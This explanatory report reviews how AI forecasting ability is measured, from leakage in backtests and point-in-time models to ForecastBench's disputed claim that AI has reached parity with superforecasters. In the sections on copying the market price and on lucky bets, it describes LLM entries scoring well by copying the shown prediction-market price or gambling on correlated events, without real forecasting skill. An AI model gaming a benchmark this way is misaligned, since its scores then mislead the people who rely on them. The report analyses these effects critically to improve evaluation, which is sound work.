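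Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's explanation of its forecast into separate claims, look up when each became public, and rerun the model with different sets of claims to measure how much each one influences the forecast. On questions from before the models' cutoffs, claims from after the as-of date accounted for 1.0–5.2% of the total influence. Date-filtered web search raised the share to 4.7–13.1%. A system that deletes such claims before the final forecast reduced the share to 0.8–1.8%, with little loss of accuracy. But the same model still makes the final forecast, and it can use a remembered outcome without mentioning it in its explanation.

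### Removing names from the text

If a model remembers what happened to a company, a tester can try hiding which company the text is about. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Glasserman and Lin (2024) found that trading on GPT's reading of headlines from its training period worked better with the company names removed. If memory were the only influence, removing the names should have made the results worse. Glasserman and Lin attribute the improvement to distraction, in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the headline. Because removing names reduces the effects of both memory and distraction, the change in results doesn't measure leakage.

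Removing the name may also not be enough. If "Kodak" were removed from the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", a model could easily fill it in. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a more thorough method called entity neutering, in which an LLM repeatedly removes identifying details from the text. But the details that identify Kodak in this headline are the same ones a forecaster needs. For many forecasting questions the method is useless, because nobody can sensibly estimate the chance that an unnamed candidate will win an unnamed election.

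### Models trained only on earlier text

Point-in-time models avoid leakage because they are trained only on text from before a cutoff date. The ChronoGPT family has a model for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024, each with about 1.5 billion parameters (the values learned in training). For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024.

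Yan and colleagues also had to keep later information out of the instruction training. Developers usually teach models to follow instructions using examples from people or newer LLMs, and these examples can reveal what happened later. Instead, they had an LLM turn each year's web pages into questions and answers, and kept only those made up of content from the page and basic connecting words.

In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained date-limited models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language understanding, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model of about the same size trained without date limits, averaged 69.2%. The gap between the 2024 model and Gemma was small on everyday physical reasoning (78.9% against 80.0%) but large on difficult science questions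 (35.1% against 54.9%). Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale rather than to the date limits.

Gemma 3 4B is itself far weaker than the leading commercial systems. A bigger limitation is that testing a point-in-time model measures only that model's forecasting ability, not how well GPT-5 would have forecast in 2015 without knowledge of later events.

The company PiT-Inference sells much larger models, some with over 500 billion parameters and what Benhenda calls effective cutoffs of January 2020. In Benhenda's test, these models' returns relative to buy-and-hold did not fall between the two periods, but this was another before-and-after comparison on only five shares.

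### Does the memory improve forecasts?

Point-in-time models also let researchers estimate how much training on later text improves backtest results. Yan and colleagues had their models label 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When the previous year's model labeled each year's headlines, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the label was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model labeled all the headlines, the figure was 0.330 points.

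Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 0.264 points, which is not the difference between those two figures. They subtracted the earlier model's label from the 2024 model's label for each headline, then measured how returns varied with this gap while holding the earlier model's label fixed. The premium is highly significant, but some of it could arise without memory, because two imperfect readings of a headline usually predict returns better than one.

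Yan and colleagues found an even larger premium, 0.401 points, for the models that Kelly and colleagues built. Yet Kelly and colleagues found that models trained on the full period did no better than point-in-time models at building monthly portfolios from news. Remembering the next day's price move is probably less useful for building a monthly portfolio.

In their study of central-bank documents, Arunkumar and colleagues found that models remembered past outcomes, but they detected no gain from it. They first gave models only the date of a past quarter and asked whether US output growth had exceeded 2%. The score was how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing would score 0.5. ChronoGPT models that could not have known most of the answers still scored up to 0.64, apparently because they associated certain periods with growth. Seven modern open models scored between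 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them scored significantly higher than ChronoGPT models restricted to text from before each quarter's outcome.

Arunkumar and colleagues then fed the models' readings of the documents into a statistical forecast of output growth. Forecasts using readings from eight models that could have known the outcomes had errors between 0.9% higher and 3.4% lower than forecasts using readings from the restricted ChronoGPT models. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the test covered only 50 quarters and could reliably detect only reductions of at least 8.8%. With 2021 left out, all eight models looked worse than the restricted ones, but none did with 2020 left out.

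Both studies can be right. With more than 61,000 headlines, Yan and colleagues could detect a much smaller effect than the central-bank study could with 50 quarters. Their models could also put a remembered price move directly into the label. In the central-bank study, the models answered questions such as whether policy was tight or loose, and memory could affect the forecast only through those answers. The central-bank forecasts may well include a small gain from memory that the test couldn't detect.

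### Frozen web archives

To stop leakage through search, testers can replace the live web with pages saved before the outcome. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* describes BTF-2, a set of 1,499 questions from October 2025 with about 10,100 saved pages for each. Using saved pages keeps out later edits, which date-filtered search lets through. But *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) points out that BTF-2 still uses today's Google results to rank the pages, so the ranking can leak later information.

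Wang and colleagues built an alternative, FABench, which ranks results using only its own archive of about 20 million news pages and old versions of Wikipedia articles. It adds live web pages after an LLM has checked them for later information. The LLM sees neither the question nor the answer, because a checker that knows the answer can remove too much. In another system, such a checker removed a forecast of award nominations because it matched the outcome, even though it was published two days before the announcement.

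FABench's checker rejected 16% of about 303,000 pages. When Wang and colleagues had it recheck 3,087 pages with more effort, it found later information in 14 that it had originally accepted.

An archive can also leave out evidence that forecasters had at the time. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on past prediction-market questions, letting them search only Reddit posts from before the as-of date. Searching the posts helped most models when people on Reddit had discussed the event, but made forecasts worse when the posts contained only speculation.

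Archives don't remove what a model learned in training, so they become less useful as new models appear. The first version of BTF used questions from early 2025, and most leading models now have later cutoffs. BTF-2's questions resolved in December 2025, the same month as GPT-5.5's cutoff. FABench can generate new questions for any past date its archive covers, but only dates after a model's cutoff are usable. For a new model, that period is often a few months, which is too short to test forecasts about the following year.

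## What do live tests such as ForecastBench fix, and what do they leave open?

Nobody knows the outcomes when forecasts are made in a live test, so they can't leak through training text, search results or the choice of questions, as they can in a backtest. Testers can therefore let forecasters search the web freely and don't have to trust a model's stated training cutoff.

Even in a live test, a forecaster can score well without forecasting skill, by copying the price on a prediction market or getting lucky on one event that decides many questions. It is also hard to compare a new model with people who answered different questions two years earlier. These problems are central to the dispute over ForecastBench, the live test behind the claim that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters.

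### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues designed (*ForecastBench*, 2024). Every night, its software collects questions from nine sources. Four are websites where people forecast events: Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other five are regularly updated datasets, such as FRED for economic statistics and ACLED for conflicts and protests. Every two weeks, the software draws a new set of 500 questions (originally 1,000).

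Half of the current questions are market questions, which come from the forecasting websites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which the software writes by filling in templates, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in the 30 days before a given date than its average over the past year. Forecasters give one probability for each market question. For each dataset question they give up to eight, each for a different date between seven days and ten years away.

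Each market question in ForecastBench comes with a "freeze value", the website's own forecast from the day the question set was created, ten days before answers are due. Teams entering AI systems receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves too little time to answer them all by hand.

The software updates the scores every night and scores dataset questions against the latest figures, so a revision to the data can change a score. In the original design, it scores a forecast on an open market question by its squared distance from the website's forecast the day before, then switches to the real outcome once the question resolves. Paleka and colleagues object that a system can do very well on open questions just by finding the current market price.

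The human forecasts come from July 2024, when 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters each answered 20 or more questions from a random subset of 200. The superforecasters had nine days. They worked alone for about the first half, then could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Each question received an average of eight superforecaster answers, and the leaderboard uses the median.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

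The first results put superforecasters clearly ahead. These are Brier scores on the human subset, with the dataset scores covering only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.093 |
| Public (median) | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.107 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best LLM | 0.155 | 0.067 | 0.111 |
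| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.165 | 0.208 |

The overall gap between superforecasters and Claude was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and the conference version of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports p < 0.001. The market column is less informative than it looks because many of its questions were still open. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25 on any resolved question, but it scored only 0.165 on the market questions. Forecasts on the open questions were scored by their closeness to the crowd's forecast, and Claude had seen an earlier version of that forecast.

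In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best LLM, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd. They had changed the scoring method, so these numbers aren't comparable with those from 2024. They extended the trend in a straight line and projected that LLMs would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

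The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. The LLMs behind the 2025 projection had no access to news.

The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Each p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Values this high mean that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish that the two are equally accurate.

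Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgment, because dataset questions often reward looking up figures and calculating base rates. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

The report warns that many confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warns that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and announces a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. The institute does not appear to have published results from that round by early December. The blogger Scott Alexander, who spoke to people at the institute in November, still cites the July report for ForecastBench in *The AI Forecasting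 Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

### Comparing new models with old human forecasts

The institute can't test a 2026 model on the questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, because many of those questions now have answers and the model may have been trained on them. Any live question set becomes a backtest for models trained after its answers are known. ForecastBench therefore accepts forecasts only on open questions, so the newest models and the superforecasters have no questions in common.

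To compare forecasters who answered different questions, the institute estimates how difficult each question was. For dataset questions, it relies on models that answered overlapping sets. Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 on questions from 2024, where lower is better, and an older model scores 0.14 on the same questions. On questions from 2026, the older model scores 0.10 and a new model scores 0.07. If the older model is as good as before, the new questions are easier by 0.04. The superforecasters beat the older model by 0.04 and the new model beats it by 0.03, so the superforecasters are still slightly ahead.

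But the older model's forecasts may have become worse, because its training data is more out of date in 2026 than it was in 2024. The new questions would then be even easier than they seem, and the method would overrate the new model. To limit this error, the institute excludes models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

For market questions, the measure of difficulty is the market's own Brier score, based on its price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, where a negative score means a forecaster did better than the market.

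Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted scores to a Brier Index, on which higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, always answering 0.5 scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Before converting an adjusted market score to the index, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, so the index is unsuitable for comparing scores from different dates. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly gave the April market scores as 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score were the same, because the average question had become harder.

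Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, disputes the parity claim. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and had little chance to update them. The company says that discussion and updating are essential to superforecasting, and that teams have outperformed individuals in randomized trials.

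The age of the snapshot is a serious weakness, as the institute acknowledges. The complaint that the superforecasters worked alone is overstated, since they spent about half of the nine days in a group stage. Neither they nor the AI systems could revise their forecasts after the deadline. Good Judgment expects that the results of a new round in the same format would also become outdated, and would prefer a continuing competition with regular updates.

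A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October report raised the opposite concern on the Effective Altruism Forum, that comparing a group's median forecast with a single LLM favours the humans, because the median is usually more accurate than the group's individual members. This concern applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

### Copying the market price

Bastani and colleagues disclosed in October 2025 that several LLMs were copying the market price they were shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with that price and typically differed from it by half a percentage point. Good Judgment complained that the July report neither mentioned this nor examined whether the new leaders were doing the same.

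In an August forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the question using ForecastBench's public data. The institute runs its own models with and without showing them the market price. Their median Brier Index on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 0.5. Submitting the shown price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better.

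Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The post says the 442 lost to the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). Some of the 442 may therefore have done as well as the price they saw.

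Before the correction, Cassi's system beat the due-date price by 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that neither result needs correction because other people had singled out both forecasters in advance. That is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the institute had singled out Cassi because it ranked high on much the same data, so Cassi's p-value overstates the evidence.

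A system that only copied the market price could not score better than the market. Cassi's system probably adds some information to the price, and the superforecasters, who also saw the price, probably did too. We can't tell from the data how any particular entry reached its forecasts. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of questions, but it could have agreed with the market without copying it.

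Dominus acknowledges that the institute had already disclosed the effects the post describes. The 2024 paper reported that the best LLMs had all been given the market price, and a separate leaderboard covers models that aren't given it. Dominus wants the main leaderboard to mark the score a model would get by copying that price. Paleka and colleagues had similarly proposed that tests give models the market price and measure how much they improve on it.

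### Lucky bets and unrepresentative questions

Many forecasting questions depend on the same few events, and Paleka and colleagues point out that this rewards gambling. Suppose every question in a test has an 80% chance of "yes" if one party wins an evenly matched election and a 20% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster answers 0.5 and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins (lower is better). A gambler who assumes the first party will win answers 0.8, and scores 0.16 if that party wins and 0.52 if it loses. The gambler does worse on average, at 0.34, but has an even chance of beating every honest forecaster.

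When many questions depend on the same event, some of the hundreds of entries will lean the right way by chance, even if nobody gambles deliberately. The top entry has probably had some luck. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with different start dates, so that a single event affects only one of them. ForecastBench's regular rounds help, but consecutive rounds can still depend on the same election.

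Scores on ForecastBench may not predict accuracy elsewhere. About half of its question bank came from the conflict database ACLED, although the original design limits the effect of this by drawing equal numbers of questions from each source. The dataset questions also followed a few templates, and the market questions reflect what users of the websites like to bet on. About half of the questions from Polymarket were about sports.

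Good Judgment makes a related criticism. The July report's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can use sports or climate statistics for these, whereas Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. Alexander lists another gap, conditional questions such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

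### Professionals and bots on the same questions

FutureEval, a series of live tournaments run by Metaculus, avoids the problem of old human forecasts because professionals and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals with strong records on the site have three days for each question and can discuss it with each other. The bots answer during the last hour and a half and can't see the professionals' forecasts, though they could still copy a forecast from a prediction market.

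In spring 2026 the bots answered 297 scored questions and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only the other 198 questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared them:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

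Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 63% and the professionals 70%, the score is about −10.5. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for each season with a professional team:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
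| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is far from statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935). It is equivalent to the bots giving the actual outcome a probability of 69.8% when the professionals gave it 70%. Good Judgment's July post cited FutureEval as evidence that professionals led "by a large margin", which was true in the first half of 2025 but not in either 2026 season.

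These results support the July finding from ForecastBench without relying on forecasts from 2024. However, they compare two teams, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer. Adding bots to a team doesn't help indefinitely, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

### Delay and noise

ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a system to its main leaderboard, because earlier rankings are too unstable. Even then, the results cover only short-range forecasts. Cassi's leading entry dates from 10 May 2026, so the July report could score it only on outcomes less than ten weeks after its forecasts. The superforecasters' three-year dataset forecasts come due in July 2027 and their ten-year forecasts in July 2034, when the AI systems of 2026 will be long out of date. FutureEval's spring questions were also short-range, all resolving within about five months.

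Results are also noisy because each event happens only once. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by only 0.01, but on any single question it is either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse. The expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. FutureEval compared professionals and bots on 99 questions in the spring, and only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions on ForecastBench had resolved by August 2026.
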